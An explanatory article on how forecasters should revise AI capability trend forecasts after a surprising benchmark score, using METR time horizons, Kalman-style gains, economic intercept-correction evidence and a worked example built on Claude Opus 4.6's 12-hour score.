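# Updating AI capability forecasts after a model release shifts benchmark scores

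## What a capability forecast is and why a new model's scores can change it

An AI capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will first be able to do a particular thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers forecasting methods based on expert surveys, prediction markets, the growth of computing power, and the extrapolation of measured trends. Trend extrapolation relies most directly on test scores, so it is the method that a single new AI model can most easily disrupt.

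The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They let evaluators compare one model (a trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-5) with another. A model's release date is the day its developer first announces it publicly. The score often comes later. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a full evaluation takes one to two weeks or more. The frontier at any date is the best score, or the best estimate of capability, that any model released by then has reached. To extrapolate the trend, a forecaster plots the frontier against release dates, draws a line through the points and reads its value at a later date.

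### Why forecasters work on a logarithmic scale

Percentage scores are hard to extrapolate because they can't exceed 100. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning their tasks become too easy to separate the strongest models. Forecasters therefore prefer measures with no upper limit, several of which have tended to grow exponentially.

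In an invented example, three frontier models released six months apart score 4, 8 and 16 minutes on some measure. These scores curve upward on an ordinary axis but lie on a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The scores are 2², 2³ and 2⁴ minutes, so extending the line gives a forecast of 2⁵, or 32, minutes for the next release. The line's current level and its slope fully describe the forecast. Forecasters usually give the slope as a doubling time, which is six months here.

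Real capabilities need not follow such a line. In METR's own comparison, an exponential curve fitted its data for models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates each model's capability without using its release date, so the straight line on the chart is an empirical finding rather than something built into the method.

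### How METR estimates a time horizon

That chart shows time horizon, which expresses a model's capability as a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A task of about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster. For most of the tasks, skilled professionals made timed attempts, and the task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times.

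Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, then

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a - b\,\log_2(t)$$

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number *a* rises with the model's ability, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The fitted values of *a* and *b* are the ones that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The 50% time horizon is the task length *t* at which the curve crosses *p* = 0.5. At that length the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b* and *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*).

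A realistic value for *b* is 0.6, roughly the average across models in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If a model has *a* = 4.2, then *a*/*b* = 7 and its 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. On a 32-minute task the log-odds are 4.2 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.2, which is a 77% chance of success; on a 512-minute task they are −1.2, or 23%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only about 26 minutes. A fairly modest change in how many tasks a model gets right can double its 50% horizon. If a successor has *a* = 4.8, its 50% horizon is 256 minutes, but its chance of success on 128-minute tasks rises only from 50% to about 65%.

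The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

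Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data, replacing the straight-line relation between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. By their estimate, models improving at a steady pace would get through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, and the chart would show something like a jump.

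The 2025 paper regressed the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It then extended the line to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. The starting level affects this date. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes and lay above the fitted line. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at the paper's rate, so starting from o3's score would have moved the estimate to the end of 2028. The slope matters more. When the paper used only the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 or even late 2026.

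A composite index also measures capability, but it combines many benchmarks into one scale instead of relying on how long tasks take people. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score on this scale is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

### Four explanations of a surprising score

A surprise is the gap between a new model's measured score and the score forecast for it. The o3 result was one. If the model had followed the long-run trend, a deviation that large would have been rare (p = 0.006). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes another from early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, roughly ten weeks after its predecessor had scored about five.

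At least four things can produce a surprising score. A level shift is a lasting jump in the frontier, after which growth continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. An outlier is a measurement far from the trend that later measurements do not confirm. It may occur because the tasks happened to suit one model. A change in the measuring scale occurs when evaluators alter the tasks, the human completion times or the statistics, so the same model would get a different score.

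In the invented series of 4, 8 and 16 minutes, the forecast for the next release is 32 minutes. The measured score is 64 minutes, one doubling above the forecast. The table shows what would follow in each case if later measurements had no noise.

| Minutes | Day of the surprise | One release later | Two later | Three later | The old 16-minute model, measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 16 |
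| Level shift | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 16 |
| Slope change | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16 |
| Outlier | 64 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 16 |
| Change of scale | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 32 |

On release day, the new score is 64 minutes whether it reflects an outlier, a level shift or a slope change, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Three releases later, most of the ambiguity is gone. After an outlier, scores return to the old trend line. After a level shift, they stay one doubling above the old forecast permanently. After a slope change, the gap grows by one doubling with each release, from one on release day to four by the third release after it.

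Waiting for more scores cannot distinguish a level shift from a change of scale, because both produce identical scores from the surprise onward. Evaluators can tell them apart by rerunning the old 16-minute model on the current version of the test. If it now scores 32 minutes, the test's scale has changed and the models' progress has not sped up. Retesting can also reveal an outlier. If the surprising score was one, a second test of that model on fresh tasks should bring its score back toward 32 minutes.

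Real data are harder to interpret than the table. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. With errors that large, a level shift and a slope change may still be hard to tell apart after three more releases. The frontier is the best score so far, so a record that is too high stands until a later model passes it. In the invented series, the next model only ties the record.

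The slope of a capability trend sometimes changes. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and OpenAI published it for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to these figures and found that the decline was about seven times steeper after February 2026. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the frontier's slope on the Epoch index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024.

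Changes of scale are also common, and they are easier to overlook. In January, METR (2026) announced TH1.1, a second version of its task suite, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and re-estimated existing models. In March, it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling assumptions that an extra penalty term had made the curves too shallow. Removing the term cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, although the models themselves had not changed. Earlier models' horizons moved less, so the correction also slightly reduced the slope of the trend. A change of scale can therefore resemble a slope change as well as a level shift.

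More often the level changes more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times behind the tasks. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which is between a third and just over half of a doubling, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. A forecaster who compared a new number calculated this way with an old forecast would see a surprise that came entirely from the change in method.

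The scale for measuring capabilities is still changing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update from METR, also warns in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that would take humans far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

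### The forecaster's choice

When a new score is surprising, the forecaster has to act before knowing the explanation. Re-anchoring means changing a forecast's starting level to fit the newest evidence, and it can be partial. The gain is the share of the surprise that the forecaster applies to the forecast. A gain of 0 keeps the old level, a gain of 1 adopts the new score, and a gain in between moves the forecast part of the way. In the invented series, the old forecast was 5 in powers of two (32 minutes) and the score was 6 (64 minutes), so a gain of one half gives 5.5, or about 45 minutes.

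Statisticians judge a forecasting rule by two kinds of error, bias and variance. If evaluators measured the same model many times, with fresh tasks each time, and the forecaster applied the same rule to each result, the forecasts would vary. Bias is the distance between the average forecast and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average, so it reflects how much measurement noise affects them. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance of the forecasts from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance.

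A small case shows how they trade off. Suppose the frontier really has risen by one doubling, from the expected 5 to 6, and that a measurement comes out one doubling too low or one too high with equal chance: 5 or 7. (If errors followed a bell curve on the log scale, the interval around Opus 4.6 would imply a typical error of about this size.)

- With a gain of 0 the forecast is always 5. Its bias is −1, its variance is 0, and the mean squared error is 1.
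- With a gain of 1 the forecast is 5 or 7. The bias has gone but the variance is 1, and the mean squared error is again 1.
- With a gain of one half the forecast is 5 or 6. The bias is −0.5 and the variance 0.25, for a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Moving the forecast halfway gives a smaller error here than ignoring the surprise or adopting it in full, but only because the true shift and the noise are the same size. If the frontier had stayed on its trend, the mean squared errors for gains of 0, one half and 1 would be 0, 0.25 and 1, and the forecaster should have ignored the surprise. If it had risen by two doublings, the errors would be 4, 1.25 and 1, and full adoption would be best. The right gain depends on how large real shifts tend to be compared with measurement error, and the forecaster can only estimate both.

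Changing the slope as well is a separate decision with higher stakes. Suppose the 64-minute score was an outlier and the frontier three releases later is 256 minutes, as the old line implied. A forecaster who had moved the line up to the new score but kept its slope would have predicted 512 minutes, one doubling too high. A forecaster who had also raised the growth rate to match the jump would have predicted 4,096 minutes, four doublings too high.

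## How far theory says to correct a forecast after a level shift

In the earlier example, moving the forecast halfway gave the smallest error because the frontier's real rise and the measurement noise were the same size. The same reasoning shows how far to move the forecast when the two sizes differ.

Suppose the forecaster knows exactly where the old trend line puts the frontier, and the frontier then moves *d* doublings away from that line. One new score, also measured in doublings, equals the true level plus a random error with mean zero and variance *s*², so *s* is the typical size of the error. The surprise is the score minus the old line's prediction, which equals *d* plus the error. A forecaster with gain *k* moves the estimated level by *k* times the surprise.

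This leaves out a share 1 − *k* of the real shift, which is a bias of (1 − *k*)*d*. It also lets in a share *k* of the noise, which adds a variance of *k*²*s*². The mean squared error in the level is therefore

$$\text{MSE}(k) = (1-k)^2 d^2 + k^2 s^2$$

With a gain of 0 this equals *d*², and with a gain of 1 it equals *s*². Full correction beats no correction whenever the shift is larger than the typical error, that is, when |*d*| > *s*. But a gain in between does better than either. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives

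$$k^* = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + s^2}$$

The best gain is 0.2 if the shift is half the size of the noise, 0.5 if they are equal and 0.8 if the shift is twice the noise.

A forecaster doesn't need to match this value exactly. Rearranging the first formula shows that a gain of *k* adds (*k* − *k*\*)²(*d*² + *s*²) to the smallest possible error, so missing the best gain by 0.1 adds only 1% of *d*² + *s*². A gain of one half beats ignoring the surprise if the shift is more than 0.58 times the noise, and beats adopting it in full if the shift is less than 1.73 times the noise. A forecaster who knows the two sizes only roughly can therefore use a gain of one half with little added error.

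More measurements justify a higher gain. If *m* scores with independent errors all measure the frontier after the shift, their average has an error variance of *s*²/*m*, which replaces *s*² in the formulas. When the shift and the noise are equal, four such scores raise the best gain from 0.5 to 0.8.

### When the forecaster does not know the size of the shift

The formula for the best gain requires *d*, which the forecaster is trying to find out. Using the surprise in its place would be a mistake. The squared surprise averages *d*² + *s*², so the forecaster would infer a shift even when the frontier had stayed on its line and only the measurement was off.

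The forecaster can instead ask how large shifts usually are. Let *q* be their variance: the average squared distance by which the frontier leaves its expected path between one release and the next. Averaging the mean squared error over all these possible shifts puts *q* in place of *d*², and the best gain becomes

$$k = \frac{q}{q + s^2}$$

This is the Kalman gain for a known starting level. It comes from the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a moving object through noisy readings. If shifts and measurement errors both follow bell curves, no other correction based on the surprise gives a smaller mean squared error.

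In practice the forecaster is also unsure of the old level. If *P* is the variance of that uncertainty, the gain is (*P* + *q*)/(*P* + *q* + *s*²), so the new score should count for more when the old level is less certain.

Statisticians call the repeated version of this set-up the local level model. At each release the level moves by a random amount with variance *q*, and each score adds its own error with variance *s*². (For a growing frontier, the level here is the height of the trend line, after allowing for its slope.) An update with gain *k* leaves a variance of *ks*² in the level, and the next release adds *q* to it. After several releases the gain settles at the value that satisfies

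$$\frac{k^2}{1-k} = \frac{q}{s^2}$$

If *q* and *s*² are equal, the gain settles at 0.62, which is higher than the 0.5 found earlier because the forecaster now starts every update from an uncertain level. If *q* is a twentieth of *s*², the gain settles at 0.2.

Updating with a constant gain is the same as exponential smoothing. The forecaster carries each old score forward along the trend line, then takes a weighted average. With a gain of 0.2, the newest score has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, note that exponentially weighted averages do well in forecasting competitions. They say the method's main purpose is to correct recent measurement errors, but it also copes fairly well with level shifts.

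A forecaster with a low gain adjusts slowly to a lasting shift. With a gain of 0.2, the forecast reflects about half of the shift after three releases and two thirds after five. With a gain of 0.5, it reflects 88% of the shift after three releases.

### Rare jumps and gross measurement errors

A constant gain is appropriate when shifts and errors both follow normal distributions. But AI progress might consist of small deviations from the trend with an occasional leap. In that case, the gain should be higher for a large surprise than for a small one, because ordinary deviations and noise rarely produce large surprises.

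In an invented example, measurement noise has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 0.5 doublings. Nine releases in ten produce an ordinary shift in the frontier, typically 0.3 doublings, and one in ten produces a leap, typically 2 doublings. If the forecaster knew the shift was ordinary, the right gain would be 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25), or 0.26. For a leap it would be 4/(4 + 0.25), or 0.94. Because the forecaster doesn't know which occurred, the best gain is an average of the two, weighted by how probable each kind of shift is given the surprise. A surprise of one doubling has an 11% chance of coming from a leap, and a surprise of two doublings has an 88% chance.

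The same arithmetic leads to the opposite advice if real shifts always have a typical size of 0.5 doublings and one measurement in ten is grossly wrong, perhaps because of a faulty test set-up.

| Surprise, in doublings | Gain if one shift in ten is a leap | Gain if one measurement in ten is grossly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

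In the right-hand column, a surprise of one doubling moves the forecast by two thirds of a doubling, while a surprise of three doublings moves it by less than a fifth of a doubling. The more extreme score is so much more likely to be a mistake that the forecaster should nearly ignore it.

So the right gain after a very surprising score is either very high or very low, and forecasters can't tell which from the score alone. Castle and colleagues point out that in economic data, a real break and a measurement error need opposite corrections, so a wrong guess can increase the forecast error.

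*A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) describes a procedure for waiting for the next observation before correcting a forecast. After one large error, the forecaster treats the observation as a one-off and keeps extending the old trend. If it was an outlier, the next forecast should be about right. If the next forecast misses badly in the same direction, the forecaster tests whether a level shift or a change of trend better accounts for both errors, and forecasts from whichever does. The gain is therefore 0 at the first surprise and close to 1 at the second, so the forecaster makes one more bad forecast whenever the shift was real.

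The detection tests used 10,000 simulated series, each with 80 observations before a change in the growth rate. When the change in growth per period was at least four times the noise, the method flagged the first observation after the change more than 90% of the time. For changes of at least twice the noise, it did about as well by the second observation. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms at close to the intended rate of 1%. In an application to UK inflation from 2021 to 2024, one set of forecasts followed inflation through its peak and decline for 16 months. Those forecasts were made afterwards, but each used only the data available at its starting date.

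### The record of full correction in economics

Economists have been correcting forecasts this way for decades. The equations in their models have a constant term, the intercept, which sets the level. When recent forecasts have been too high or too low, forecasters often add the latest error to their next forecasts. This is called intercept correction, and its simplest form is a level correction with a gain of 1. It used to have a poor reputation, and one of its nicknames was "con adjustments".

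Its defenders point to how economic forecasts usually fail. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) reviewed the possible sources of forecast error, including wrong equations, badly estimated coefficients and inaccurate data, and concluded that unexpected level shifts are the main cause of forecasts that keep missing in the same direction.

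The theory of the correction comes from *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996). The paper shows that adding the latest error at every future step removes the bias entirely if the intercept changed before the forecast and any trend in the equation did not. But the latest error also contains that period's random disturbance, which the correction carries into every forecast. One step ahead, this doubles the variance of the forecast error, because the error includes last period's disturbance as well as next period's. Further ahead, the variance more than doubles. Correcting when nothing has changed causes no bias, but it still increases the variance this much.

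They then tried the correction on a model of UK wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated the model on data up to the end of 1979, then made new forecasts each quarter, up to 12 quarters ahead, until the data ended in early 1993. The relationship between the three variables appears to have changed in the 1980s, so the uncorrected model kept forecasting wages that were too high. The table combines the bias and spread they report for wages into one root mean squared error, in percent.

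| Quarters ahead | No correction | Latest error added | Average of last four errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

Adding the latest error improved forecasts up to a year ahead but made longer ones worse. At 12 quarters, it cut the bias from 8.9% to 3.2% but raised the spread of the errors from 3.7% to 12.2%. Averaging the last four errors left slightly more bias (4.1%) but much less spread (8.0%), so it did best at every horizon. This follows from the *s*²/*m* rule, which, according to the 1996 paper, applies only if all the averaged errors come after the break.

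The damage at long horizons arises partly because this kind of model predicts changes in wages, so an error added at every step partly accumulates, much as a change in the growth rate would. By contrast, lifting an AI capability trend line by half a doubling leaves it half a doubling higher at every later date. The wage results are therefore a better warning about correcting slopes than about correcting levels.

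Routine correction can also do worse than leaving the model alone. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, compared several strategies for forecasting output growth and the gap between one-year and three-month Treasury bill rates, in 118 sets of forecasts up to eight quarters ahead. For the interest-rate gap, always carrying recent errors forward was much worse than never correcting. The best results came from treating recent observations as outliers, leaving them out when estimating the model and adding no correction to the forecasts. This was because the years before 1982 contained many one-off disturbances, while the years after 1982, which made up most of the test period, contained no breaks to correct for.

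Castle, Clements and Hendry's 2016 overview describes one case where correction worked and another, from roughly the same years, where it failed. In the successful case, they forecast annual UK economic growth with an autoregression, a model that predicts a series from its own recent values. They estimated it on data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast one quarter ahead for the 14 quarters from early 2008 to mid-2011, which included the deep recession after the financial crisis. The uncorrected forecasts were too high by 1.13 percentage points on average, with a root mean squared error of 1.65 points. Adding the previous quarter's error to each forecast reduced the average error to 0.10 points and the root mean squared error to 0.98. In this case the spread of the errors also fell, presumably because the model made similar errors in consecutive quarters.

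The correction always lags by one period. Near the bottom of a recession, it still contains the previous quarter's large error, so it pushes the forecast down just as growth starts to recover. Timberlake, a distributor of statistical software, describes this pattern in UK growth forecasts from a related method. Those forecasts overshot somewhat at the turning points but were still much closer to the outcomes than the unadjusted model's.

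For UK unemployment from 2009 to 2014, the same kind of correction raised a standard model's root mean squared error from 0.90 to 1.10 percentage points. Unemployment had not shifted away from the model's predictions. Although output fell by about 6% in the recession, unemployment rose only from 5.5% to about 8%, and the uncorrected model forecast it well. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, the more adaptive methods forecast it more accurately.

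The samples are small, with 14 quarters for growth and six years for unemployment. The growth forecasts also used figures published in 2011, after some revision. Forecasters at the time had only rougher first estimates, so corrections made in real time would have carried more measurement error.

### Breaks that come after the forecast

No choice of gain protects a forecast against a shift that has not yet happened. Suppose the frontier moves by *d* before the forecast and by another *f* afterwards. An uncorrected forecast of the later level misses by *d* + *f*. Full correction removes the error of *d* but adds some noise and leaves the error of *f*. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, state the general result that adaptive devices can offset breaks that occurred before the forecast, but no method is robust to unanticipated later breaks.

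Correcting for a level shift is most valuable in short-range forecasts, because later releases can shift the level again. If shifts are independent and have a typical size of half a doubling per release, ten further releases produce a combined shift with a typical size of about 1.6 doublings. Knowing today's level exactly would not reduce that uncertainty, so a long-range forecast needs a wide interval however well the forecaster corrects for the latest shift.

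### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show why discarding all the data from before a break can increase forecast error. The older data bias the estimate towards the old level, but they also reduce its variance, and the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias.

Suppose a forecaster has two scores from after a one-doubling shift, each with a typical error of one doubling, and has adjusted every score for normal growth. Averaging only the two new scores gives a mean squared error of 0.5. Including one old score with equal weight introduces a bias of a third of a doubling but lowers the variance to a third, so the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, falls to 0.11 + 0.33 = 0.44. Adding a second old score brings the error back to 0.5, and adding more increases it further.

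With a two-doubling shift, including even one old score raises the error to 0.78. With a half-doubling shift, every old score helps, and including eight cuts the error to 0.26. Pesaran and Timmermann prove a more general result: old data are more useful when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the data have become noisier since. A forecaster who has just seen one surprising model score has only one observation after the break, and often noisier data too.

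Their proofs assume that the forecaster knows when the break happened. In practice its date and size are hard to estimate, so they also suggest averaging forecasts from several data windows, which they expect to work best for fairly small breaks. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, give each period between breaks its own weight, usually between zero and one, rather than keeping or discarding old observations entirely. Partial weight on old data amounts to a partial gain, and the method produced smaller errors in their simulations.

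The case for using old data is stronger for a capability trend's slope than for its level, because releases from before a pure level shift still contain full information about the growth rate. The forecaster can fit one slope to all the data while allowing the level to jump at the break. Using only releases from after the break would leave too few points. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window of at least two or three times the number of quantities to estimate. A straight line has two, level and slope, so the window should hold at least four to six releases.

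A model that fits past breaks closely can still forecast badly. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) fitted two models to monthly UK output in 2019 and 2020, including the pandemic lockdowns. A simple autoregression fitted the period very poorly, while a version with seven added terms for outliers and level shifts fitted it closely. But the simple model forecast the next 18 months well, and the more complex one did badly. They trace such failures to breaks that change both the level of a series and how it responds to its own past.

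### A worked example: from 5 hours to 12

Claude Opus 4.6 is a real example of how these formulas work. It scored about 12 hours, up from its predecessor's 5 hours some 2.5 months earlier. Its 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the suite were long enough to test it.

Suppose the forecaster had expected the horizon to double every 7 months. In 2.5 months it should have grown by 2.5/7 = 0.36 doublings, from 5 hours to 6.4. The surprise was log₂(12/6.4), or 0.91 doublings.

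The 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, gives an estimate of the noise, *s*. It spans log₂(66/5.3) = 3.64 doublings. A 95% interval for a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so *s* is 3.64/3.92, or 0.93 doublings. The surprise was about as large as the typical measurement error. Even if the frontier had been exactly on trend, noise alone would have produced a miss at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

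The gain then depends on how large the forecaster thinks real shifts usually are:

- If they are typically half a doubling, the gain is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.86), or about 0.2.
- If they are typically 0.9 doublings, as large as this surprise, the gain is about 0.5.

The next table shows forecasts for these gains and for gains of 0 and 1. Each forecast starts from the level that gain gives on the day of Opus 4.6's release and uses either the 7-month doubling time or a faster one of 4.3 months. All figures are in hours.

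| Gain | Level on release day | 10 months later, 7-month doubling | 10 months later, 4.3-month doubling | 24 months later, 7-month doubling | 24 months later, 4.3-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 17 | 32 | 69 | 307 |
| 0.2 | 7.3 | 20 | 36 | 78 | 348 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 24 | 44 | 94 | 420 |
| 1 | 12 | 32 | 60 | 129 | 575 |

At ten months, the level and the slope matter equally. A forecaster who adopts the new score in full but keeps the old growth rate predicts 32 hours, as does one who ignores the score but switches to the faster rate. Choosing a gain of 1 instead of 0 changes the forecast by 0.91 doublings, however many months ahead the forecast is. The choice of slope changes it by 1/4.3 − 1/7, or 0.09 doublings, for each month ahead, which adds up to 0.91 doublings after about ten months. By 24 months, the choice of slope changes the forecast by 2.2 doublings, a factor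 of 4.4, while the choice of level still changes it by a factor of 1.9.

Few forecasters would choose an extreme gain for the level. Gains of 0.2 and 0.5 give levels only 0.27 doublings apart, and after three months the choice of slope makes a larger difference.

The same holds for forecasts of dates. With a gain of 0 and a 7-month doubling time, the frontier reaches one working month (167 hours) about 33 months after the release. Adopting the new score in full brings that date forward by about 6 months, while keeping the old level and adopting the faster growth brings it forward by almost 13 months.

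This doesn't mean the forecaster should change the slope in response to the surprise. A line drawn through just the two scores would imply a doubling time of two months and predict about 400 hours ten months later. If the 5-hour score was as noisy as the 12-hour one, the standard error of that slope is about 0.5 doublings per month, as large as the slope itself. A second surprise wouldn't show whether the slope had changed, either. Going from a 7-month to a 4.3-month doubling time adds 0.22 doublings over a 2.5-month gap between releases, about a quarter of the noise. The simulated changes that Castle, Doornik and Hendry could reliably detect by the second observation were at least twice the noise.

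The example simplifies in several ways, and three of them make the calculated gains too low. One is that it treats the interval as symmetric, when on the log scale the real interval extends 1.2 doublings below the 12-hour estimate and 2.5 above it. The trend forecast of 6.4 hours is below the estimate, where the interval implies noise of only about 0.6 doublings. Using that figure raises the gain from about 0.2 to 0.4 if shifts are typically half a doubling, and from about 0.5 to 0.7 if they are typically 0.9 doublings.

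The calculation also treats the 5-hour starting score as certain, although it was an estimate. If that estimate had a typical error of half a doubling, the lower of the two gains would rise from about 0.2 to almost 0.4.

Models tested on the same tasks share some of their errors. If the suite inflates the scores of two successive models equally, the shared error cancels out of the surprise. The surprise is then less noisy than the interval suggests, so the forecaster should apply more of it to the forecast. But the shared error also stays in the level of the whole trend line, and neither changing the gain nor adding scores from the same suite can remove it. If half of the noise variance of 0.86 were shared, averaging four models would reduce the variance to 0.54, compared with 0.22 if all the errors were independent.

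## How much one model's score can tell

The typical error of 0.93 doublings in that worked example came from the 95% interval around Claude Opus 4.6's score. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data already collected to estimate how much a result would vary with different data.

METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model attempts each task several times. The bootstrap that METR describes has the same three layers. One sample takes four steps:

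1. Draw 80 families at random from the 80. Some families come up more than once, so others drop out.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each drawn task, draw from the model's attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the logistic curve to the resulting data and read off the 50% horizon.

METR repeats the sampling many times and takes the middle 95% of the horizons as the interval. It draws whole families first because a model that solves one task in a family often solves the others too, so ten such tasks provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Any given family is missing from about 37% of the samples, so a horizon that depends heavily on a few families will vary widely from sample to sample.

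### Why the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours

Opus 4.6's horizon depended on a few task families because the suite has few tasks that were hard for it. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

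Failures on long tasks bring the fitted curve down to 50%. In samples that leave out several of these failures, the curve falls so slowly that it crosses 50% beyond the longest task in the suite. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task METR used, so it is an extrapolation. The lower limit is firmer because the suite has many more tasks of up to a few hours. Adding long tasks helps. When METR increased their number from 14 to 31, the upper limit for the previous model, Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

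The point estimate of 12 hours also depended on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, and METR re-estimated the models' horizons without those tasks. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, five of which are in METR's suite. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these five, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

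Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The RE-Bench tasks reward optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this in other tests too. So the high scores are probably genuine but reflect a particular strength that these tasks happen to measure. If Opus 4.5's horizon is still taken as five hours, the surprise on the private tasks alone would have been about 0.2 doublings instead of 0.9.

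### The correction of 3 March

When METR added Opus 4.6 to its results page on 20 February 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. Eleven days later it corrected a mistake in the curve-fitting, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours and changed the interval to 5.3 to 66 hours. Any forecast that used the first estimate as its starting level therefore started 0.27 doublings too high.

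The cause was regularization, an extra penalty term that made the fitted curves too shallow. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, so its log-odds at two hours are 1.39. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles, the curve reaches 50% after 2.3 doublings, which puts the model's 50% horizon at about 10 hours. If they fall by only 0.5, it takes 2.8 doublings and the horizon is almost 14 hours. The shallower curve gives a longer horizon even though the model's success rate on two-hour tasks is the same. For weak models, the penalty lowered the 50% horizon instead.

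The correction changed the surprise less than it changed the score, because it also lowered Opus 4.5's horizon. METR's January figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. Extrapolating from that figure at a seven-month doubling time and comparing the result with 14.5 hours gives a surprise of 1.1 doublings. The corrected figures give 0.9, a decrease of less than 0.2 doublings before rounding.

Failures on easy tasks can raise a strong model's measured horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

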